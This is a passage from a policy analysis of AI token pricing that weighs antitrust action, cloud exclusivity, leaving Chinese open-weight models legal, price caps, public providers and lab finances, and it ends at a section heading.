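They have asked for something like it. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, worry more that the law deters legitimate cooperation, and they support a bill to prevent this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised a harder case by asking its contributors whether an agreement between labs to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities would need special protection.

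The labs have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration was hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest another way to organise safety talks. This makes the trade hard to arrange. If Miller is right, the labs can already do much of the security work, so they are unlikely to give up valuable weights for permission to do it. They might give them up for the broader exemption, but the administration opposes it.

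The trade also conflicts with Thompson's law, at least for the newest models. Thompson would let American startups distil them, while the Manhattan Institute would help the labs prevent this and offer startups a scheduled release instead.

### Exclusive deals with cloud companies

The government could also use antitrust law against the deals that tie labs to cloud companies. These companies rent out the computers that models run on and have invested billions of dollars in the labs. An exclusive contract can prevent other cloud companies from selling a lab's model, and a cloud company that sells its own AI products may favour them over a competitor's.

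The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, began examining these ties in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency ordered five companies to provide information, and that its chair at the time, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether the ties gave dominant companies undue influence or privileged access. The FTC (2025) published the resulting staff report on the partnerships in January 2025.

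In a separate investigation of Microsoft, FTC officials asked competitors about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud servers and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Holmes in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*. The investigation continued under President Trump, and Fortune (2025) reported that about a third of the questions in one demand for information dealt with AI. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the agency was still expanding the investigation in February 2026, with demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors.

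Two months later the companies ended the exclusivity themselves, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft gave up its sole right to sell OpenAI's models, which left OpenAI free to make deals with Amazon and others. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. The FTC has not announced an outcome. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which became public in September, is about dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026), not exclusive contracts.

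Ending an exclusive cloud deal lowers prices less than publishing a model's weights does. Suppose a lab charges a cloud company $15 per million tokens for a closed model, including serving costs, and the cloud company resells them for $20. Competition from other clouds can remove the $5 markup, but the lab still sets the $15 price. With an open-weight model, competing hosts can push the price down to the serving cost. Antitrust action on cloud deals therefore does less to lower the price of the leading models than to widen labs' choice of partners and give smaller developers a fair chance to sell through the big clouds.

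### Leaving foreign models legal

The cheapest measure for the Treasury is to leave Chinese open-weight models on the market. Some in the administration have reportedly considered banning them. Brookings compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. It says American buyers got higher prices and less choice, American carmakers innovated less, and Chinese companies came to dominate other countries' markets even faster. Brookings expects a ban on the models to weaken the incentive to innovate in the same way and to invite retaliation.

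Brookings gives no figures for these effects, and a carmaker protected from imports may keep workers and factories that a government values for other reasons. But the comparison with cars understates the case against a ban in some respects. A Chinese carmaker earns money on every car it exports, while an American host can download a Chinese model and keep most or all of what customers pay, depending on the licence. A ban would take that business away. It would also be harder to enforce than a tariff, because customs officers can stop a car at a port but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, questions whether the government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

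A ban could be expensive for the companies that obeyed it. At mid-2026 prices, a business with a million routine tasks a month would have paid about $28,000 to run them on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and about $210,000 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored almost the same. The extra cost would be smaller for a company that used K3 and larger for one that had to rebuild a product around the new model.

Opponents of a ban still have to answer the chairmen's security concerns. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government, by its own account, objected to fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, and that stopping them doesn't require a rule against open weights. The government could prosecute both directly. That would address the complaint about theft, but it wouldn't help a power company that has installed a model with a hidden flaw.

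The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for makers of business software, addresses that risk by pointing to how companies use models. On 2 December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and cited lower AI costs as one of the benefits across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In August the group had argued in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026) that companies save money when they can match each task to a suitable model instead of sending everything to the most expensive one, and that restrictions would raise their costs and reduce competition.

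BSA wants the government to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. BSA would also hold organisations responsible for how they deploy a model, regardless of how the developer released it. The August post doesn't mention China, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a right to choose among open models would be much less useful if it excluded them.

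BSA also asks federal agencies to buy neutrally, judging systems on performance, security and fitness for purpose. The House chairmen, by contrast, want agencies to favour American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from contract work. Under BSA's proposal, a contractor could use a Chinese model that passed the agency's security checks, and an American developer would have to win the order on merit.

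## The case for price regulation or a public provider

Federal support for open models and a more open market would both rely on competition to lower prices. Some legal scholars doubt that a few large companies will compete hard enough. They think AI is becoming basic infrastructure, like electricity or the telephone network, and want the government to regulate how companies sell it or to offer some of it directly.

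### Why savings might not reach users

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman set out the legal case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They too worry that AI tends towards natural monopoly, and they expect only a few companies to supply each kind of model. Several of the largest companies work in more than one layer, so they can sell a model to a smaller company while competing with it for the same customers.

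Narechania and Sitaraman argue that antitrust law deals poorly with this, and point to a 2009 Supreme Court decision about internet access. AT&T's rivals complained that it charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own service to the public cheaply. The court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale, so it didn't have to offer prices that let them compete. A startup that builds its product on Claude and competes with Anthropic's own tools could lose an antitrust suit for the same reason. Antitrust cases can also take years, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply before the harm occurs.

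zrainbow, in *The Missing Public-Policy Ecosystem Behind Expensive AI Tokens*, adds an example from electricity. The Chinese essayist cites a study by Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal of American states between 1994 and 2016. In the states that deregulated power generation, generating costs fell but wholesale prices didn't fall with them. The gap between the two grew by $11.15 per megawatt-hour from 2000 to 2016, and the extra profit raised household bills.

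Token prices have behaved differently so far. The same essay cites an OECD estimate that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by almost 80% between early 2024 and April 2026, without price regulation. zrainbow replies that AI still feels expensive because agents use far more tokens and every intermediary adds a margin. The point about margins is fair, but a customer whose bill rises because an agent does more work still pays less for each token.

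The worry about concentration is more convincing for premium models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. It suggests that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which the lab that has just released the best model can charge monopoly prices for a few months.

### Four tools

Utility regulation offers four main tools. A price cap sets the most a lab may charge. An equal-terms rule lets a lab choose its price but requires it to charge similar customers the same amount. A basic-service duty requires a lab to sell one cheap product alongside its other products. A public provider is a government-owned service that customers can use instead of a private one.

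| Tool | What officials would measure | Who would set the price | Legal power today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Price per token or per completed task | A regulator | None at federal level without a new law |
| Equal-terms rule | Differences in price, speed and access between similar customers | The lab | Possibly the FTC's power over unfair competition |
| Basic-service duty | Price, quality and monthly allowance of the basic product | Congress or a regulator | No general power, though an agency might make it a condition of a contract |
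| Public provider | The provider's costs, fees and quality | The provider, within its budget and founding law | Agencies run research computers, but a service for the public would need money from Congress |

### A price cap

No one in US politics appears to have formally proposed a cap on token prices, and the main proposals in Congress deal with other matters. Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 covers infrastructure, competition, safety, jobs and national security, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety and jobs, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). The halt would probably make tokens more expensive by prolonging the shortage of computing power.

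Supporters of a price cap could point to mobile roaming in Europe. The European Union lowered the maximum wholesale prices that phone companies could charge one another, and in 2017 it abolished the extra fees for customers travelling in other member states. zrainbow notes that by the summer of 2019, travellers were using 17 times as much data as before the reform. The European Commission later found no general rise in domestic prices.

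A cap on token prices could rule out the model that does a task for less money, because tokens from different models, unlike megabytes from different carriers, aren't equivalent. A cap of $15 per million output tokens in September 2026 would have allowed Kimi K3, which cost $2.00 a task. It would have barred GPT-5.6 Sol at its list price of $20, even though Sol could match K3's score for $1.18 a task. zrainbow opposes a cap for this reason, and also expects that labs would respond with queues, shorter memory or weaker models.

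The regulator could cap the price of a completed task instead. zrainbow proposes an index that would come close to measuring this. Testers would run typical jobs, such as translation or contract review, and publish the success rate, the time people spent checking the results, and the median and 90th-percentile cost of an acceptable answer. But an agent's token use can vary thirtyfold between attempts at the same task, according to a study the essay cites, and a lab could tune its models to the chosen jobs. zrainbow intends the index only to help buyers compare products, and a legal cap would need a much more reliable measure.

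Even with a good unit, the regulator would still have to set the cap. Utility regulators usually start from a company's costs and add a reasonable return on its investment. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model that will be useful for a year, the regulator allows a 10% return, and serving costs $1 per million tokens. If the regulator expects customers to use 500 trillion tokens, it would set the cap at $3.20 per million, which is $1 for serving and $2.20 for the investment and return. If customers use only half as many, the lab recovers $550 million of the $1.1 billion it was due. A water regulator has time to correct such a mistake because pipes last for decades, but an AI model may be out of date before the next review.

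### The same terms for every customer

The most developed American proposal would let the lab set its own price. Ramzanali and Rajan wrote it for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group that Sitaraman directs. They base it on the case of Windsurf, a coding-tool startup that relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, and within a month Anthropic gave the startup less than five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, though the acquisition never went through.

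Their draft law would forbid a lab from unreasonably treating similar customers differently in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to new versions. The lab's own applications would count as customers, and the lab would have to publish its prices. It could still charge more for faster service, refuse to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries, and act against fraud. The draft doesn't mention distillation, so a court might have to decide whether a lab could turn away a startup that wanted to copy its model.

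Ramzanali and Rajan think that the FTC could try to impose such a rule under its existing powers, but that the rule would be the first of its kind in modern times and would certainly end up in court. They prefer an act of Congress. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) repeated the call in May. Tom Wheeler is a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted similar net neutrality rules for internet providers.

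An equal-terms rule wouldn't necessarily make tokens cheaper. Xiong's *Intelligence at Marginal Cost* reports that Anthropic let subscribers on a $200 monthly plan use up to $5,000 worth of computing. The maker of an independent coding tool couldn't match that plan if it had to pay $5,000 for the same use. If a regulator judged the subscribers and the toolmaker to be similar customers, Anthropic would have to close the gap, but it could do so by charging its subscribers more, which would still give startups a fairer chance.

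Enforcement is also difficult, as Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge. A regulator would have to audit how a lab treats thousands of customers, or rely on complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman consider it easier to forbid a company from operating in two layers, as Congress did in 1906 when it stopped railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in. In AI, they would apply such a ban most readily to cloud companies that also develop models.

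### A basic service at a low price

Telephone regulators have long required companies to serve unprofitable customers, such as households in remote areas. A basic-service duty would require the same of the large AI labs.

If Congress required the labs to sell each subscriber 10 million tokens a month for $1, and those tokens cost $5 to serve, the labs would lose $80 million a month on 20 million subscribers, or almost $1 billion a year. They could recover this from other customers, or the government could compensate them. China faced the same choice with rural telephone service. According to zrainbow, the OECD warned that requiring China Telecom to provide this service without funding would weaken the company and could delay construction in the west of the country. China later subsidised the work and chose companies through competitive tenders.

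The regulator would also have to keep raising the required quality, or labs could meet the duty with an obsolete model. The benefit to ordinary users might be small, because the labs already offer free chatbots. Developers would gain more, since their programs need a reliable supply of tokens at a predictable price.

### A public provider

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) calls for publicly owned cloud computing, data and models alongside regulation of the private industry. Private companies couldn't raise prices too far without losing customers to the public provider. Evidence from internet access offers some support for this idea. A Harvard study cited by zrainbow looked at 27 American markets where a community-owned fibre network competed with private ones, and found that the community network was cheaper over four years in 23 of them.

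A government could acquire the computers in several ways. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026) suggests that, if the AI boom collapses, Congress should let national laboratories and state computing projects buy data centres from bankrupt owners. The same group's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists an earlier proposal by Joel Dodge. He argued in 2024 that the executive branch could obtain the hardware under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supplies for national defence.

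Renting the machines would be quicker. The pilot for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource already gives researchers a mix of public and commercial computing. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in 2021 that giving researchers credits for commercial clouds would strengthen the companies that a public provider is meant to restrain. Narechania and Sitaraman agree, and want the resource to own its machines.

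### CalCompute

In 2025, California passed a law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, that includes plans for a public provider: a computing cluster named CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. It must include a cloud platform that the project fully owns, with staff to run it and train its users. Its purpose is to support AI research and safety testing, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so it wouldn't sell cheap tokens to the public.

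CalCompute has hardly begun. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, a group of 14 experts and representatives is supposed to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but the group can't form until the legislature provides money. The coalition was still nominating members and asking for funds when it wrote its undated account. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026), published in July, lists no CalCompute item among the university's ongoing increases or its one-time grants of more than $9 million, though the state could pay through another agency.

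An outside group has sought donations to write the official report, according to Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*. Less than a month before the deadline, CalCompute appears to have no budget or design. New York is further along with Empire AI, a $400 million consortium of universities, but it too serves researchers.

### Tokens on the phone bill

China already sells tokens through state-owned utilities. In May 2026 its three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, began offering monthly token plans that resemble mobile data plans. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports that China Telecom charges individuals 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) for 10 million tokens and 49.9 yuan for 80 million, and that its plans for developers and small businesses start at 39.9 yuan for 15 million. In Shanghai, China Mobile sells 400,000 tokens for 1 yuan in partnership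 with Tencent, a private company. Customers there can pay through their phone bills.

These prices are low but not remarkable. China Telecom's smallest personal plan costs 14 cents per million tokens, the same as the average on OpenRouter in late November, and its smallest business plan costs about 37 cents. Ten million tokens would cover about 116 agent requests of the average size on OpenRouter. PulseAugur's *China's Telecom Giants Launch AI Token Packages Amidst Developer Cost Concerns*, a machine-written summary of a news report, says that developers expected to pay five to six times the price of existing AI subscriptions, and that some of the carriers' frontline staff didn't know about the plans.

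The plans are therefore weak evidence that public ownership makes tokens cheaper, but better evidence that a utility can make them easy to buy, because it already bills almost everyone. Even so, Sixth Tone's *China's Top Phone Companies Launch Packages Covering AI Use* cites insiders who said the main customers were government bodies and state-owned companies. China Telecom is planning for much greater demand. Xiong reports that it has committed 17.4 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) over five years to a "Token Factory" that will supply computing for AI services.

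### Could a public provider keep up?

Critics often argue that a public provider would fall behind. Frontier labs replace their best models every few months, while a government agency may need years to win a budget, order chips and build a data centre. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2024) dismisses the Vanderbilt plan for a government-built AI system, from chips to applications, as full of gaps and logical fallacies.

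A public provider could avoid much of the delay by hosting an existing open-weight model. Such a model might be several months behind the frontier, which matters little for routine work. But private hosts already compete to serve these models. If a host spends 20 cents per million tokens and charges 25, an equally efficient public provider could cut the price by at most 5 cents without a subsidy. Margins are probably larger on premium models, but the public provider would have nothing comparable to sell.

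Narechania and Sitaraman make only a modest claim about prices. They expect a public cloud to increase competition "marginally", and also value it because it would give researchers affordable computing and the country another supplier if a private one failed. If the House chairmen's proposed bar on Chinese models applied to a federal provider, the provider might also have to wait for a competitive American model before it had much to offer in the cheap market.

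## The case for leaving prices to the labs

People who favor federal support, open-market rules or price regulation assume that token prices need outside pressure to come down. Those who would leave prices alone give two different reasons. Dean Ball worries that cheap models will drain money from frontier research, which is a reason for the government not to push prices down further. Thompson thinks the labs can afford lower prices and will offer them without being told to. These positions are in tension, because Ball's worry is much weaker if the labs can thrive on lower prices.

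### Ball on investment

Ball made his argument in the post of 17 July 2026 about Kimi K3, which onusoz (2026) reprinted in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter capital spending on AI, most of which goes on chips and data centres. He doesn't spell out every step, but his reasoning seems to be as follows. A lab funds its next model from the margin on its current one, or from investors who expect such margins later. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, any host can sell it for little more than the cost of serving it, and the lab has to cut its price or lose customers. Investors who expect this put less money into the next model.

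If no company can earn back the cost of training, someone else has to pay. Ball thinks the state probably will, and would provide AI as "digital public infrastructure". He called this "full AI communism" and a dystopia, and said it was what China proposes. As evidence, he cited lobbyists who had asked him for a federally funded data centre. He thinks many people who call for faster AI development don't regard building and serving frontier models as a legitimate business.

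The argument is stronger against some measures than others. Federal computing for open-weight developers and Thompson's distillation law would both create more cheap substitutes, and a price cap would directly cut the labs' margins. Paying OpenAI or Anthropic to sell cheap tokens would do neither, as long as the payment covered what the lab gave up.

Doing nothing wouldn't protect the labs' margins either, since K3 is already on the market. Anyone determined to protect them would have to restrict Chinese models, and Ball doesn't favour a ban, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi. Ball also stands by his 2024 claim that America would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI.

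### Faster adoption, weaker rewards

Mowshowitz accepts part of Ball's argument. He points out that by "decelerationist" Ball meant slowing progress in the largest frontier models, while many critics thought he meant slowing the use of AI in general. Mowshowitz thinks open models clearly speed up adoption in the short term, and he welcomes that. They also let other developers build on published work, which he believes mattered a great deal in the past. onusoz made the same point sarcastically, writing above the reprinted post that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science.

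Mowshowitz weighs these benefits against the smaller financial reward for innovation. He thinks the smaller reward would probably outweigh the benefits if governments made frontier labs publish their best models, which would go much further than the voluntary releases the Manhattan Institute proposes. He doesn't say which effect is larger for weaker measures, and the answer probably depends on how far open models trail the labs' best models.

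### Stout's reply

Kristian Stout answered Ball in the Truth on the Market article that also opposed rules against open weights. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Stout points out that the state doesn't have to supply such goods, and that open-source software is the standard example. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do, became the foundation of Android and of much of the cloud industry. Investment in computing continued, and companies made their money on data, distribution and applications instead. A company can gain by making one product free if this raises demand for another product it sells.

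Stout argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will wipe out the investment needed to reach it. He reasons that free substitutes do the labs little harm if customers keep paying extra for frontier models. If customers switch, they have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price, which Stout sees as ordinary competition.

*Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay from the week of K3's release, offers some support for the idea that customers will keep paying. It discusses the investor Gavin Baker's milder version of Ball's argument. Baker suggested that competition from models like K3 could force OpenAI and Anthropic to sell tokens closer to cost, so that more of the profit from AI would go to hardware makers. But he acknowledged that K3 was weaker at difficult reasoning, where customers may gain most from a better model, and that the labs also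 sell coding tools and other products built around their models.

Stout's dilemma leaves out a third possibility. Customers may value every advance highly but pay the lab for it only until a copy appears. The research would then be worth doing, but the lab might never recover its cost, as in the earlier example where a copy arrived after six months and the lab lost money. Patents exist to deal with this problem. Its seriousness for AI depends on how much of the open models' performance comes from copying, and Ball himself doubts that distillation explains K3's performance.

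Cost weakens the comparison with Linux. Many companies can improve an operating system a little at a time, but a frontier model needs an enormous training budget before anyone can use it. Mowshowitz considers a similar objection based on Android, which Google gives away, and presumes that this approach wouldn't be financially viable at current levels of AI spending. OpenAI alone spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Meta have reasons to fund open models, but they would need very large gains from their other products to justify matching that budget.

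Stout is more convincing about the fear that Chinese labs will drive out American ones and then raise prices. A company that sells at a loss to destroy its rivals has to recover the money later by raising prices, but a lab that has published its model's weights can't stop other hosts from selling that model cheaply. The lab could still keep later versions closed. Alibaba stopped publishing its leading models earlier in 2026, according to Stratechery, and then seems to have changed its mind.

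### Thompson's forecast

Thompson begins with the shortage of computing, which lets sellers at every stage charge a markup. Nvidia earns large margins on its chips. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, resells computing to Anthropic at a further markup. Anthropic can afford this because its own customers pay still more for tokens. Thompson calls the result a price umbrella, meaning that high prices at the top of the market make other sellers look cheap even if their costs are no lower.

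While the computing shortage lasts, a lab has little reason to sell cheap tokens, even profitable ones. Suppose an hour on a server costs $10 and produces either $30 worth of premium tokens or $12 worth of cheap ones. The lab makes a $2 profit on the cheap tokens but gives up a $20 profit on the premium ones. Once it has more servers than its premium customers need, it can gain by using the rest for cheap tokens. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes the same choice at Microsoft, which could have sold more computing to cloud customers but kept it for its own products because they earned higher margins. A law that forced labs to sell cheap tokens today would therefore take some computing away from customers who pay more for it.

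Thompson claims that the labs can produce answers at the lowest cost. A provider saves money if its model needs less memory, does less calculation per token or reaches the answer in fewer tokens, and if it can group many customers' requests together to keep its chips busy. The frontier labs have a head start of several months on all of this, so Thompson concludes that whoever leads at the frontier is also best placed to win the market for older levels of ability.

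He also thinks the labs' pricing reflects habits from a time when training used more chips than serving and every sale had to help pay for the next training run. He expects those habits to fade as serving grows.

Even if Thompson is right about costs, low costs don't guarantee low prices. In his own commodity example, supplier A charges twice its cost as long as buyers need supplier C. His forecast therefore depends on the strong competition that worries Ball.

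Some investment analysts also doubt that the lowest prices are sustainable. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says that they are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders are funding the difference. If so, a frontier lab couldn't match those prices at a profit even with the lowest costs in the industry, and the prices might rise once the lending stopped.

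### What the labs earn and spend

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, and an amendment a week later that added the third quarter. Revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and had taken $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. The high price of short-term computing fits Thompson's account of a shortage.

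Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, warns that this category covers more than serving customers and so doesn't give a gross margin. But it suggests a lower limit for the margin. If all spending in this category had gone on serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 42% of its revenue in the third quarter and 52% in the second. Some of the money went on developing models, so the margin on serving was probably higher, unless Anthropic had large serving costs outside this category.

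That makes PitchBook's (2026) estimate from before the filing, a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, look low. The economist Brad DeLong cites a much higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thinks Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. A 70% margin is possible, since serving would then have cost about $5.1 billion in the third quarter, leaving $4.8 billion of the computing expense for everything else.

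OpenAI's finances look worse. In the first quarter of 2026, it had serving costs of $3.5 billion and revenue of $5.7 billion, leaving a gross margin of 39% (龙, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). Research and development cost almost four times the remaining $2.2 billion. In the second quarter, revenue rose to $6.7 billion and the operating loss grew to $12.3 billion (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*). In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

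| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q1 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Serving costs | – | – | $3.5 billion | – |
| All computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | – | – |
| Research and development | – | – | $8.6 billion | – |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$9.3 billion | –$12.3 billion |
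| Source | Rijo, Sacra | Rijo, Sacra | 龙 | 张 |

Thompson expects revenue from inference to outgrow the cost of training, and Anthropic's figures fit that so far. The company earned 58 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, and $1.77 in the same months of 2026. OpenAI's gross margin also improved, from 33% in early 2025 to 39% a year later, but its customers' payments still fell far short of covering its research spending.

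None of these accounts lists safety spending separately, so investors can't work out how much safety work the margins pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the prospectus closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety so as to sound like a normal business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, in this case responsible AI development.

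### A 20% price cut

OpenAI's first-quarter figures show how a price cut would affect the money available for research. The table shows the effect of a 20% cut to all of OpenAI's prices, assuming that serving costs rise in proportion to use.

| | Revenue | Serving costs | Left for research and other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual first quarter | $5.70 billion | $3.50 billion | $2.20 billion |
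| 20% cut, same volume | $4.56 billion | $3.50 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 20% cut, 50% more volume | $6.84 billion | $5.25 billion | $1.59 billion |
| 20% cut, twice the volume | $9.12 billion | $7.00 billion | $2.12 billion |
| 20% cut, 50% more volume, each token 20% cheaper to serve | $6.84 billion | $4.20 billion | $2.64 billion |

With volume unchanged, a 20% price cut removes more than half of the money left after serving costs. Volume has to slightly more than double to make up for it. If each token also becomes 20% cheaper to serve, a 25% increase in volume is enough. If serving costs don't fall, a 40% cut would reduce revenue to $3.42 billion, less than it costs to serve the customers, so every extra sale would add to the loss.

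A lab with a higher margin needs less extra volume to recover from a price cut. If Anthropic's margin is 70%, SemiAnalysis's figure, a 20% price cut pays for itself once volume has grown by 40%. At PitchBook's figure of 44%, volume has to grow by 83%. How far Anthropic could afford to cut prices therefore depends on which figure is closer to its true margin.

Anthropic's recent results don't settle how customers respond to lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but new customers and better models could explain much of the increase. Revenue after computing and infrastructure costs grew by only about $1.1 billion, because those costs rose too.

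The calculation gives a reason to let the labs choose when to cut prices. A lab can wait until its serving costs have fallen, while a regulator may impose the cut too early. But a lab whose customers are reluctant to leave can also wait much longer than it needs to.

### Spending since Kimi K3

There is little sign so far that K3 has made the labs more cautious, as it should have if open-weight models deter investment. By early November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future spending, including deals signed in October, with nearly all of the total going to computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In the spring, the company had forecast a cash burn of $25 billion.

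This is weak evidence against Ball, since the labs might have spent even more without K3, and five months is a short time to change plans for data centres. But it counts against the idea that a single strong open-weight model quickly scares investors away.

The commitments could also help produce the lower prices Thompson expects. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within a year of the end of September, and Sacra estimated its annualised revenue at $80 billion in October. Once Anthropic has to pay for the computers whether or not anyone uses them, it is better off selling cheap tokens than leaving the computers idle. The shortage may also be easing already. In early December, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

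Lower prices wouldn't immediately leave the labs short of research money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it is offering 825 million shares, according to its *S-1/A*. OpenAI already relies on investors for most of its research budget. Ball's argument is really about these investors, because they are paying now for profits they expect much later. 张 reports that OpenAI forecasts it will break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, and many more open-weight models will have come out by then.

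## Whether low Chinese prices depend on state support

The case for paying American developers to make cheap models is stronger if Chinese prices are artificial. The House committees think they are. They say leading Chinese developers run up heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and that foreign users pay for it later. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that create lasting dependence. According to the fourth of the committees' five findings, the phase of making money from that dependence has already begun.

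Whether state support keeps Chinese prices low is a separate question from whether those prices will rise. They could be low because of the state and never rise, or low for ordinary commercial reasons and rise anyway. The effect of ending state aid also depends on what it pays for. If it covers part of the cost of serving a model, the price has to go up when the aid stops. If it pays for developing models, ending it would mean fewer new ones, but hosts could keep selling the existing ones at today's prices.

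### DeepSeek's margin

DeepSeek is the best test because its prices are among the lowest anywhere and some of its financial figures have leaked. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, Zhang relays reports by The Information and Bloomberg that the company took in about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of 2026. Its gross margin was 82.9% on sales through its API, which lets developers' programs use its models, and 44.6% for the whole company, slightly above the 39% that OpenAI reported for the first quarter.

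The high API margin is deliberate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. To meet that target, a server that costs 60,000 yuan and lasts five years would have to bring in 6,000 yuan a month. It would lose 1,000 yuan a month in value, leaving a margin of about 83% before electricity and other running costs.

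Subsidised computing could hide some of DeepSeek's costs, but its serving costs were only about 17 yuan for every 100 yuan of API sales. If the state were paying half the true cost, that cost would be 34 yuan, still well below the 100 yuan of sales. The state would have to pay more than about 83% of the true cost for DeepSeek to be selling below cost.

The figures come from unnamed sources and describe one company, and the average includes months before DeepSeek's large price cut in late May. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) cites an industry insider as saying that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's rule. The newspaper is state-run and doesn't say how the insider knew.

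### Efficient models and cheap power

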